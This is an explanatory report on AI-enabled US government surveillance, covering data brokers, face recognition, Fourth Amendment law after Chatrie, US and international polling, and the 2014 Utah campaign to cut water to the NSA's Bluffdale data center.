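# Public Opinion on AI-Enabled Government Surveillance and the Politics of AI Infrastructure

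## How AI changes state surveillance and why data centers are involved

AI-enabled state surveillance is a public authority's use of machine learning to identify, track or profile people, or to search large numbers of records about them. It depends on AI infrastructure, mainly data centers (buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere) and their power and water supply, but also networks of AI-equipped cameras. In the United States, opposition to new data centers and to AI-powered police cameras grew quickly in 2026. Many Americans also fear that the government will use AI to watch them. It is hard to establish how much of the opposition comes from that fear, because people also object to data centers over electricity bills, water, noise and land, and because people can fear surveillance without taking political action, such as attending a zoning hearing.

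### What AI adds to older surveillance

States kept files on people long before computers, and for most of that time gathering the information was the hardest part. Phones and the web made it easy. In Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (The Hill, March 2026), Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said the limit had moved from collecting information to analyzing it. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two US advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) recorded every cell phone call in, into and out of at least two countries, one of them the Bahamas. No staff could listen to all of those calls. AI loosens this limit on analysis in several ways.

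Recognition software turns images into records. A face recognition program converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, built so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the list with a stored collection and returns the most similar faces, ranked by score. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before police act on it. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after relying on false matches. Vehicles are easier to identify, and an automated license plate reader (ALPR) photographs passing cars, reads each plate and files it with the time and place. Some networks, such as Flock's, let one police department search the cameras of many others.

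Monitoring speech used to require a person to listen to it, often someone who knew the language. Software now transcribes and translates recordings, so analysts can run word searches on archives they could once only sample. The transcripts also contain errors, and a misheard name looks the same as a correct one.

Joining separate databases is probably the larger change. A broker's file lists phones by an advertising identifier, a police file lists cars by plate, and a social network lists people by username, so ordinary software has no common field for matching them. AI can instead match patterns, such as two records that keep turning up in the same places. Nazzaro reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) receives taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger data from airport security. Immigration and border agencies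 also buy from companies. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* lists a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, and the Border Patrol's access to the face recognition company Clearview AI.

A language model lets an official search databases by asking a question in ordinary English. It converts the question into searches and summarizes the results, work that once required a programmer and weeks of reading. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Department of Homeland Security has bought tools from Palantir and Babel Street that combine social media monitoring with visa records and produce automated threat assessments of foreigners on visas. Mistakes in a summary are hard to detect when it draws on a million records, more than anyone could read.

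### One person's week

Take an invented case: a nurse in an American suburb who has a phone, a car and a public social media account.

Her phone has a weather app with permission to read her location. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways such data reaches the market. A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, may pay the app's developer to include some of the broker's code. The location may also be shared through automated auctions for advertising space, where a request for bids can send the phone's advertising identifier and coordinates to many companies at once, and those that lose the auction can keep the data. An agency buys the resulting file, which shows that a certain phone spends its nights at one address, its weekdays at a hospital, Tuesday evening at the county building and Thursday afternoon at a clinic.

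The location file contains no names, but few phones are regularly at one particular house overnight and at one particular hospital during work shifts, and property or utility records supply the name. The ACLU and CDT single out this step of attaching names to anonymous location trails as work that AI does faster than any person and for thousands of phones at a time.

With her name, the agency can find her car registration, then search automated license plate reader (ALPR) scans for her plate number. The scans show her car near the county building at 6:40 p.m. on Tuesday and outside a church across town on Saturday, when she left her phone at home. Her public posts include a complaint about Tuesday's hearing and a photograph with two friends. The model puts all the records in chronological order and summarizes her week.

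The agency can also search without a suspect by listing everyone whose phone or car was near the county building on Tuesday and who later posted something critical.

### Which steps need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. When police look for evidence of a crime, they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause. Much therefore turns on whether getting a record counts as a "search". The position in December 2026 is uneven:

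| What the agency does | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Orders Google or a phone carrier to hand over her location | Generally yes |
| Buys similar location data from a broker | Agencies say no; no court has squarely decided |
| Looks up her car in plate scans | The Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Reads her public posts | No |
| Orders a company to hand over her private messages | A warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the data |
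| Joins the records and questions the result | No general requirement |

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they acquire phone location records from Google, even if the records cover only two hours. Police had solved the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union by using a geofence warrant to obtain location records for phones within 150 meters of it around the time of the crime. Google's service logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could identify the floor of a building it was on. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose protection for records they give to a bank or telephone company. It reasoned that phone users do not share their movements in any normal sense just by using an app. The Court left a lower court to decide whether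 the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which had protected a week or more of cell tower records, both concerned data that police compelled a company to produce, not data they bought. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main statute on such records, restricts demands made to communication and computing providers but does not cover brokers, so agencies buy data from them. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had bought location data from US smartphones for two and a half years and required only internal approval to search it.

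The argument for letting agencies buy data is that they compel no one, since the seller consents, and that any member of the public could have bought the same data. The second point does not apply to products that brokers sell only to agencies. A declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) limits "commercially available information" to what the general public can buy, which excludes data sold only to governments.

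Critics answer that payment should make no difference. Jake Laperruque of CDT, whom Resch quotes, compares the practice to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge. If the Constitution protects the record itself, months of purchased location data can hardly need less protection than two hours of Google's. If it protects people only against compulsion, the government can buy the data from a willing seller. The reasoning in *Chatrie* leans toward the first view, which makes the agencies' position harder to defend than it was before June, but they have not given it up. ICE argues that advertising identifiers raise no constitutional concern because they are not phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, call this claim spurious because buyers can trace the identifiers back to people. They also doubt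 that courts will settle the matter soon, since agencies keep their purchases secret and people cannot challenge searches they don't know about.

Plate scans are a closer legal question. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper because a driver on public roads is in plain view. In *Chatrie* the Court gave two reasons why that case did not apply to phones: the beeper was crude, and it stayed on public roads. A large plate reader network is far from crude, which helps those challenging the scans, but it sees only what is on the road, which helps the police.

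Lawmakers have given the least attention to the last row of the table, joining and questioning, but Congress has long fought over one step of that kind. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers, including messages from Americans who write to them, and the dispute is over whether the FBI needs a warrant to search this collection for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, cites FBI figures of 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The authority lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a yearly court approval that runs until about March 2027. A legislature could therefore require a warrant to search data the state already holds, but no such rule covers a file made from bought locations,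 plate scans and posts.

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required government agencies to get a warrant before buying data from brokers, but the Senate did not take it up. H.R. 7901, a 2026 House bill that has not become law, would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. The scale of the buying is partly unknown. ODNI published its first report on intelligence agencies' commercial data purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that the report widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and other parts of the government, and calls for law enforcement agencies to disclose their purchases.

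### What a data center does, and for whom

Every record in the nurse's file is stored on a computer, as is the model that processes it. These computers are usually in a data center, a large building with rows of servers, cooling equipment, and heavy power and network connections. Companies also use these buildings to store many of the emails and photographs that people open on their phones, which is what "the cloud" means. AI has increased demand for data centers because training models and answering users' questions both take large numbers of specialized chips.

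Some technology companies build data centers for themselves. Other operators lease space to tenants, who may rent out computing time to thousands of customers. One of those customers might be a firm that sells software to police, in which case three contracts separate the police department from the data center's operator. The same chips can match faces and draft marketing copy on the same day.

People who live near a data center can seldom find out what runs inside it. Local approval normally deals with land use, noise, traffic, power and water, and the application does not have to list software. Developers often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Knowing the tenant's name helps only a little, because the tenant's customers are also confidential and their work can move between sites within seconds. Encryption may prevent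 even the operator from reading that work. Residents therefore cannot confirm a suspicion of surveillance, and developers cannot easily disprove it.

Where companies keep data affects what a state can get. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes investigators shifting to "tower dumps", in which a carrier must list every phone that connected to a given cell tower, and to location data that federal agencies buy from the advertising market.

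### Three routes from fear to opposition

Fear of surveillance could turn into opposition to a building or a camera network by at least three routes.

On the direct-use route, the facility itself serves surveillance, or residents have reason to think it does. They would then cite a specific agency, contract or function when they object, and would oppose some facilities but not others. A binding promise about how a facility will be used should win some of them over.

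On the symbolic route, the tenant hardly matters, because the data center stands for an industry or government that people already distrust and is the part of it they can reach. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly told Nazzaro that the alarm after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance was "the culmination of decades of cultivated mistrust" of both technology companies and the government. If this route matters most, promises about how a data center will be used will do little to reassure people, because they do not believe those making the promises.

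Secrecy during the approval process can lead residents to oppose a data center. When they learn that officials signed confidentiality agreements or that nobody will name the tenant, they take the secrecy as proof of what they suspected. If this explanation is right, opposition should rise sharply when residents learn of the secrecy, and early disclosure should reduce opposition.

These hypotheses can be tested against the local campaigns and national disputes since 2013. A rival explanation is that people who already oppose a data center because of their electricity bills pick up surveillance as one more argument.

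### Use rules and siting rules

Two kinds of law address these objections. A use rule limits what a technology may be used for. It might, for example, require a warrant for brokers' data or ban face matching. A siting rule governs whether, where or on what terms someone may build a facility. Examples include zoning conditions and moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts to approvals or construction.

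Rules on how agencies may use data apply wherever the data goes, but they don't reduce the noise or remove the transformers near a data center. Rules on where data centers can be built can protect the neighbors, but the computing can move to another county, and the agency may notice no difference. The two kinds of rule overlap for camera networks, because a camera has to be on a particular street to record it, and removing the camera ends that surveillance. Some cities combine both kinds in a surveillance technology ordinance, which requires public notice, a written use policy and a vote by an elected body before police acquire a tool.

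The rules people demand may depend on which ones they can get. Only Congress can bind federal agencies by statute, and it has not regulated brokers' data, while a county board meets every month and takes public comments. People also have a principled reason to target the infrastructure. Guariglia urged them to watch what the government builds, since "use cases tend to come later". Once a system exists, a legislature can quickly repeal the rules limiting its use. This is a good argument for restricting cameras but a weaker one for blocking data centers, since most of what data centers do has nothing to do with the state and blocking one leaves the others running.

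### How to read the polls

Much of the evidence on motives comes from surveys, and the wording of a question can decide the result. Some questions are open-ended, while others ask respondents to choose from a list the pollster wrote. Suppose 4 percent of a data center's opponents mention surveillance in answer to an open-ended question and 45 percent tick it on a list. Both figures can be right, because the open-ended question measures how many had surveillance in mind and the list measures how many agree once someone brings it up. A list is therefore a poor guide to why people came to a hearing.

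A split-sample experiment randomly assigns respondents to different wordings. Half might read about "a data center" and half about "a data center that government agencies will use". Because the assignment is random, a gap in support beyond sampling error comes from the wording. With 500 respondents in each half and support near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

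Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Four in five people might want a warrant requirement for data from brokers without any of them changing their vote over it. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem or to rank several. Behavior is a further check, because speaking at a county meeting takes an evening, while answering a poll question takes almost no effort.

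## What surveys say about fear of AI surveillance by the state

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about government surveillance. Far fewer mention it when asked how they feel about AI, and many who object to surveillance in general accept it when the target is a suspect or when it would reduce crime. Surveys in other countries, most of them about facial recognition, show similar shifts.

### American answers in 2026

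The most detailed recent figures come from YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), an online survey of 1,003 adult US citizens conducted on June 15–18 with a margin of error of 4 points. Asked whether the fight against terrorism and crime justifies collecting and analyzing Americans' phone and internet data, 59 percent called it an unnecessary intrusion, 20 percent called it justified and 21 percent were unsure. When asked about collecting such data to reduce the threat of terrorism, 48 percent thought the government went too far, while 8 percent thought it did not go far enough. Seventy-two percent were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers to target political opponents or suppress dissent. Fifty-seven percent believed that the government was currently monitoring citizens' faces in public with facial recognition, including 32 percent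 who thought it was monitoring their own.

The questionnaire hardly mentions AI, apart from questions about facial recognition and a proposal to require transparency about AI in government decisions, which 81 percent supported. The answers therefore measure fear of surveillance in general, including older methods such as phone taps.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults on February 17–23, 2026, and found that 71 percent expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected it to become more secure. Respondents may have had hackers, advertisers or the police in mind, so only part of the 71 percent can count as fear of the state. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 67 percent also had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in August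 2024. Some of them may distrust officials' motives, while others may only think officials are slow.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted June 12–15, 2026, that made them choose whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Fifty-two percent chose Big Tech and 47 percent chose big government, whereas in 2019 government had led by 58 percent to 35. People do not necessarily fear the state less than they did then. Respondents who feared both had to pick one, and "big government" also brings taxes and regulation to mind. Some voters who picked Big Tech may even have been thinking of state surveillance, since agencies buy much of their data from companies.

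### Where surveillance ranks among fears about AI

The largest survey to compare fear of surveillance with fear of other AI harms comes from Anthropic, an AI company. For its Public Record (Anthropic 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. Job loss was the most common worry at 64 percent, followed by dependence on AI for thinking at 56 percent and misinformation at 52 percent. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the top five.

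Anthropic gave no percentage for surveillance, which ranked fifth, but for every harm outside the top three, most respondents were "not worried," so fewer than half must have been worried about surveillance. The bar for counting as worried was low, and respondents were reacting to a prepared list. Anthropic also did not separate surveillance by governments from surveillance by companies. The company has an interest in how the public sees AI and chose the harms on the list, though it has no obvious reason to want surveillance ranked fifth.

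Other pollsters leave surveillance out. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 asked people to rate the risk of several consequences of AI's growth. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports the shares who saw a high risk as 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for many lost jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54 percent for greater inequality and 33 percent for human extinction. Government surveillance is not among the five risks ABC reported, so the results don't show whether people consider it a higher or lower risk than extinction.

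*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. The question about human control barely measures fear of surveillance, because a police department that uses AI to follow someone still keeps it under human control. A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is somewhat more relevant. In September 2026, 52 percent of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, but the humans they had in mind could be criminals, foreign armies or their own government.

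In June 2026, Fox News asked voters an open-ended question about how they felt about AI, and 2 percent gave answers about privacy. Some of the 10 percent who called AI frightening or dangerous, and of the 3 percent who mentioned potential for abuse, may also have had surveillance in mind. Even counting them, the share is small compared with the 72 percent who told YouGov in the same week that they were concerned about the government using surveillance against its opponents. In the same Fox poll, 67 percent opposed having data centers in their area, so most of those opponents had not mentioned privacy when asked about AI.

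### Facial recognition in four countries

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, compared attitudes to facial recognition in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. They surveyed 6,633 people online in August and September 2019, recruiting them through more than 100 phone apps with small rewards such as vouchers. The respondents therefore resemble each country's internet users, who are somewhat younger than the whole population. Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition*, used the same survey to analyze a separate question about facial recognition "in public". Except in the last two rows, the table gives the percentage who somewhat or strongly accept the technology.

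| | China | Britain | US | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 | Kostka and colleagues |
| Accept it in public | 50 | 39 | 35 | 37 | Steinacker and colleagues |
| Accept it if central government runs it | 60 | 47 | 35 | 37 | Kostka and colleagues |
| Accept it if a private company runs it | 17 | 20 | 30 | 15 | Kostka and colleagues |
| Accept it if both run it together | 53 | 51 | 48 | 58 | Kostka and colleagues |
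| Expect it to increase security | 62 | 62 | 64 | 54 | Steinacker and colleagues |
| Trust government institutions a lot | 61 | 10 | 10 | 23 | Steinacker and colleagues |

American acceptance of facial recognition is 48 percent in general but 35 percent for its use in public. Many people who answered the general question were probably thinking of unlocking a phone, the use that respondents had seen most often. Part of the gap arises because the general figures leave out people who had never heard of the technology. In Germany the two figures are almost the same.

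Only 15 percent of Germans accept facial recognition run by a private company and 37 percent accept it run by the central government, yet 58 percent accept it when the two run it together. Almost all state surveillance technology already involves a private supplier, so Kostka and colleagues suspect that people know little about how such systems work.

The Chinese figures need careful interpretation. When asked whether the government had ever used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, 50 percent of Chinese respondents chose "don't know", compared with 32 percent of Americans. Some of the Chinese respondents may not have known, and others may have thought it unwise to answer.

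*AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how adding AI changes people's views of traffic cameras. Its 601 participants in China, Europe and the United States rated three kinds: conventional cameras monitored by human operators, AI cameras that detected violations and identified vehicles and pedestrians, and AI cameras that also showed offenders' faces and names on roadside screens. In all three regions people preferred the conventional cameras and liked the public screens least, but Chinese respondents accepted the AI versions more readily than Europeans or Americans did. The researchers recruited partly by having participants pass the questionnaire on, so the results are weak evidence of national averages. The comparison between cameras is more reliable because each person rated all three.

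### What makes people more willing to accept it

Steinacker and colleagues estimated how strongly different beliefs went with acceptance of facial recognition in public, holding the others constant. In the American sample, people who expected the technology to increase security had about 1.9 times the odds of giving a more accepting answer. If 35 percent of people without that belief accepted the technology, about 50 percent of those with it would. Worry about terrorism went with about 1.3 times the odds, which would raise 35 percent to about 42. Worry about crime made no detectable difference in any of the four countries. Privacy made by far the largest difference. Americans who saw the technology as a threat to their privacy had roughly a tenth of the odds of those who did not.

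These are correlations, and support for facial recognition could be the cause rather than the effect. Someone who already likes the technology might tick "security" and leave the privacy box blank for that reason.

The common explanation, trust in government, fits China, where 61 percent trust their institutions a lot, but not the rest of the table. Britons trust their government less than Germans do, yet accept facial recognition slightly more. Trust may still help explain differences between individuals. In a survey in six European countries cited by Kostka and colleagues, people who trusted political institutions tended to think that surveillance technology made them safer, while those who worried about the government's intentions saw mainly a loss of privacy.

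Experiments give firmer evidence about cause. *Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?* (Siegel, 2013) reports a split-sample experiment on 883 registered US voters in October 2008. Half were asked whether they agreed with the government "monitoring internet usage", and the other half were asked the same question with the words "in an effort to prevent terrorism" added. The added words raised support by more than three quarters of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "neither agree nor disagree". Among people who did not use social networks, the average rose from about 1.0 to 1.8. Mentioning terrorism removed most of the opposition, but the average respondent still did not support the policy.

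Siegel also found that the effect shrank among heavier users of social networks and almost vanished among the heaviest. The evidence for this is weak, because only 13 respondents spent two hours a day or more on such sites and the result was significant only in a one-sided test. If the finding is right, the security argument should have become less persuasive since 2008, when about 28 percent of the sample used social networks. In YouGov's 2026 sample, only 3 percent had no social media account, and only 20 percent called data collection justified even though the question mentioned terrorism and crime.

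Frightening people seems to raise support for surveillance less than giving a policy a purpose does. *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* reports an experiment that put participants through a cyberattack or a conventional terrorist attack in virtual reality and compared them with a control group. Support for surveillance did not differ significantly between the groups, although in the control and cyberattack groups, people who felt more threatened supported it much more strongly. With 163 participants in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

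Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian surveillance and public support for digital governance solutions*, ran survey experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia. Making people aware that the government could misuse digital tools lowered support for those tools in all five countries, which range from an autocracy to established democracies.

### Do most people oppose AI surveillance?

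Support for surveillance depends first on what people think they would get in return. The question behind the 59 to 20 split in YouGov's survey gave terrorism and crime as the purpose of data collection but didn't say that it would reduce them. YouGov later asked the same people whether they would sacrifice more personal privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism". 34 percent would, 38 percent wouldn't and 28 percent were unsure, and the gap between the first two groups is well within the margin of error. A program that demonstrably worked could therefore face much less resistance than surveillance with no guaranteed benefit. But supporters of a real program can seldom guarantee results, so the second question is more artificial than the first.

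Opinion shifts even further with the person being watched. YouGov asked whether it was acceptable for the US government to monitor the online activity of 20 groups, among them these:

| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 75% | 11% |
| Suspected domestic extremists | 69% | 14% |
| People convicted of a crime | 59% | 22% |
| Political activists | 41% | 41% |
| People who attend protests | 34% | 51% |
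| Journalists | 29% | 54% |
| US citizens | 24% | 60% |

The categories in this table overlap, since many protesters, journalists and suspects are US citizens. A program that scans everyone to find suspects falls under several of them, so an agency could call it a hunt for terrorists, a campaigner could call it monitoring of citizens, and each could cite a majority from the table.

People also distinguish between agencies. YouGov asked how often technology companies should hand over customers' data on request. For the FBI, 35 percent said always or usually and 31 percent said rarely or never. For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 27 percent said always or usually and 44 percent said rarely or never, including 31 percent who said never, about twice the FBI's 16 percent. Answers also vary with how a poll describes the user. Kostka and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 56 percent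 of Americans trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that a year later, Brewer and colleagues found that less than a quarter trusted the government's use of it. The two surveys differ in more than that wording, but respondents clearly think of different people when asked about "law enforcement" and "the government."

Most Americans accept government surveillance only under certain conditions. When YouGov asked about using facial recognition to monitor a citizen's face in public, 52 percent found it acceptable only if the person was under investigation for a crime, 26 percent said it was never acceptable and 9 percent said it always was. Responses on monitoring phone location were similar, with 60 percent accepting it only during a criminal investigation. Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial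 recognition* reported similar views among 20,107 adults in 26 countries in 2019. Two thirds supported their government's use of AI and facial recognition to maintain order under strict regulation, 19 percent wanted no such limits and 16 percent wanted a total ban.

The condition people choose resembles a rule on use, specifically a warrant requirement. But their opinions about exact rules are not firm. In the YouGov survey, 43 percent supported banning police from using facial recognition and 35 percent opposed a ban. Yet 61 percent had found the technology acceptable always or for suspects. Since 61 and 43 add up to more than 100, some people must have both supported a ban and found the technology acceptable.

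### Why a 70 percent majority may move few votes

Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data and 30,000 do not. Suppose also that 2 percent of the supporters (1,400 voters) would change their vote over the issue, as would 4 percent of the opponents (1,200 voters), perhaps because they work in law enforcement or have been victims of crime. A candidate who takes the popular side gains 200 votes, or 0.2 percent of the total, and only if the other candidate takes the unpopular side.

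Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. Anthropic found support for government involvement in AI among 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans, and when supporters of both parties agree, neither party gains much by raising the issue. Where surveillance does divide people, the division may follow existing loyalties. In YouGov's survey, 51 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of government surveillance and 31 percent approved, but many of those who disapproved had probably voted against him.

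Small groups have more influence in local politics. If 2 percent of a county's 50,000 adults attend a hearing, 1,000 people turn up, more than most hearing rooms hold. National polls are a poor guide to local campaigns because a county board hears from the people who attend, while pollsters give those people's views no extra weight.

Fear of surveillance can also keep people silent. A quarter of YouGov's respondents had at some time decided not to post something or send a message because they were concerned the US government might monitor it, and 46 percent thought surveillance made people less likely to express political views online. Speakers at public hearings usually give their names for the record, so some of the people who fear surveillance most may never appear there, and a count of the speakers who mention it would miss them.

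## Campaigns against surveillance centers in Utah and Oakland after 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a technician for a US defense contractor, leaked documents about the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records and internet communications. Within a year, angry opponents in Utah were trying to cut off the water to an NSA data center, and others in Oakland, California, were trying to stop the city from building its own surveillance center. Both campaigns came before today's AI and took the direct-use route from fear to opposition, since opponents could name the agency behind the facility and object to what it did.

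### The water supply in Bluffdale

The NSA's Utah Data Center, in Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City, cost $1.7 billion. The city sells the agency water to cool the center's computers, and the Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the center would need a million gallons a day. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2014), Bluffdale issued $3.5 million in bonds to pay for water lines and agreed to a water price below its own guidelines to win the contract. Gizmodo reported that the NSA's price was $2.05 per thousand gallons, while large customers typically paid $3.25. City leaders expected the new pipes to attract businesses.

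At first the center used far less water than forecast. AP (2014) reported that use peaked at 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, about a fifth of what the center would have used at a million gallons a day. Bluffdale still received about $29,000 for that month because the contract set a minimum payment. These figures became public only after the Tribune requested them under Utah's open records law. The city refused at first, citing the NSA's view that releasing them could threaten the site's security, but a state committee ordered it to hand them over.

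Activists saw the water contract as a weak point. They worked from the *4th Amendment Protection Act*, a model bill from the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power. The bill would forbid a state, its cities and their contractors to help any federal agency that claims the power to collect people's electronic data without a specific warrant. They could not provide services to such an agency, spend public money on helping it or use its data in criminal cases. A city that broke the rule would lose state grants for a year, and an official who knowingly broke it could never again hold public office in the state. In These Times' *Cutting Power to the NSA* reported that legislators had introduced the bill in Utah and 15 other states.

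Marc Roberts, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored the Utah version, H.B. 161, in 2014. *HB161*, a summary by Libertas Institute, a Utah group that backed the bill, describes similar prohibitions and a right for any citizen to sue to enforce them. Bluffdale could have kept supplying water for some years, because the bill let it honor its existing agreements until it had paid off the bonds.

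The bill defined a surveillance agency as any federal agency that routinely collected and stored electronic data on citizens and claimed the right to do so without their consent or a warrant. That definition might fit many agencies besides the NSA. The *Fiscal Note* (2014) from Utah's Office of the Legislative Fiscal Analyst estimated almost no effect on the state budget if the definition covered only the NSA. If it covered other agencies, Utah could lose $484.5 million in federal funds that fiscal year and $1.85 billion a year afterwards.

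Two days after the date on that estimate, a House committee voted 11 to 1 to send the bill to "interim study", a review between legislative sessions, ending its chances of passing that year. AP reported that the committee had approved the bill, but the Utah House of Representatives' *Notice of Bill Returned to Rules Committee* (2014) records only the referral.

When another committee took the idea up that November, no member voiced outright opposition, though some worried about the state telling cities to whom they could sell water. Roger Barrus, a Republican, objected on financial grounds to subsidizing the NSA "on the back of our citizens". Members of the public spoke mostly about spying. Joe Levi, a county Republican official, told the committee that it was "a bill about civil rights". Roberts tried again in January 2015 with HB 150, although the governor had by then expressed support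 for the NSA's work in the state, as Libertas Institute's *HB150* notes.

The NSA center never lost its water supply. Grist reported that it consumed more than 126 million gallons between October 2024 and September 2025, or about 345,000 gallons a day, a third of the original forecast. In 2026, Utah passed a law requiring new large data centers to report their water use, but it was a response to concern about local supplies rather than surveillance. The threshold is 75 acre-feet a year. The NSA center used about 390, but centers that were already operating are exempt, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*.

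### May a state refuse to help?

The campaign relied on the anti-commandeering rule, a constitutional principle that bars the federal government from ordering a state to carry out a federal program, even though federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) traces the rule through three Supreme Court cases. In 1992 the Court struck down a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In 1997 it held that Congress could not require local police to run background checks on gun buyers. In 2018 it held that Congress could not forbid states to authorize sports betting, because forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much a command as requiring it to pass one.

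A state therefore has a strong legal basis for refusing to lend its police or records to the NSA, but withholding water from a federal building is harder to defend. Courts strike down state laws that obstruct the purposes of federal law, and Knapp (2015), in *Obstacles Loom for States' Proposed "Fourth Amendment Protection" Laws*, thought the Utah bill would probably be struck down for that reason. The bill's stated aim was to refuse support to a federal agency, and courts give the federal government particular latitude on national security. Maryland's legislative staff had similar doubts about that state's version of the model bill, writing in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2014) that it was "unclear if this bill can even be implemented". The bill died in committee within days.

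Knapp also described a quieter approach that would be harder for the federal government to defeat. A city could decline to renew its water contract for its own economic or political reasons. Congress could respond by trying to take the water rights by eminent domain, attaching conditions to federal funding, or passing a law ordering states to help, but the anti-commandeering rule would be an obstacle to such a law.

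The law has since moved somewhat in the campaigners' favor. In July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) dismissed a federal lawsuit arguing that Minnesota, Minneapolis, Saint Paul and Hennepin County obstructed federal law by limiting their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The judge answered by quoting a 2019 appeals court ruling on a California law: "refusing to help is not the same as impeding." *Attorney General Ellison wins dismissal of Trump lawsuit* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists similar dismissals in California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York.

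Those cases concern what state and local employees do with their time and information. A water utility that denies service to one federal agency alone faces a further obstacle, because states may neither regulate the federal government directly nor discriminate against it or "those with whom it deals", according to the State Democracy Research Initiative, a research group at the University of Wisconsin. H.B. 161 was also vulnerable on this point because it barred companies that supported a surveillance agency from state contracts.

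A neutral reason, such as limited capacity, helps a city that wants to refuse water to a federal facility. In 2026, Social Circle, a Georgia city of 5,000 people, kept the water off at a warehouse where the Department of Homeland Security planned to hold up to 10,000 immigration detainees. A councilman told Kirkland (2026) of Georgia Public Broadcasting that the city did not have the capacity. In Pennsylvania, the federal government has appealed state orders that blocked water and sewer service to planned detention centers (Martínez and Bilinski, 2026). Bluffdale, Utah, could hardly have claimed a shortage in 2014, because it had laid pipes for the NSA data center, which was using a fifth of the expected amount of water.

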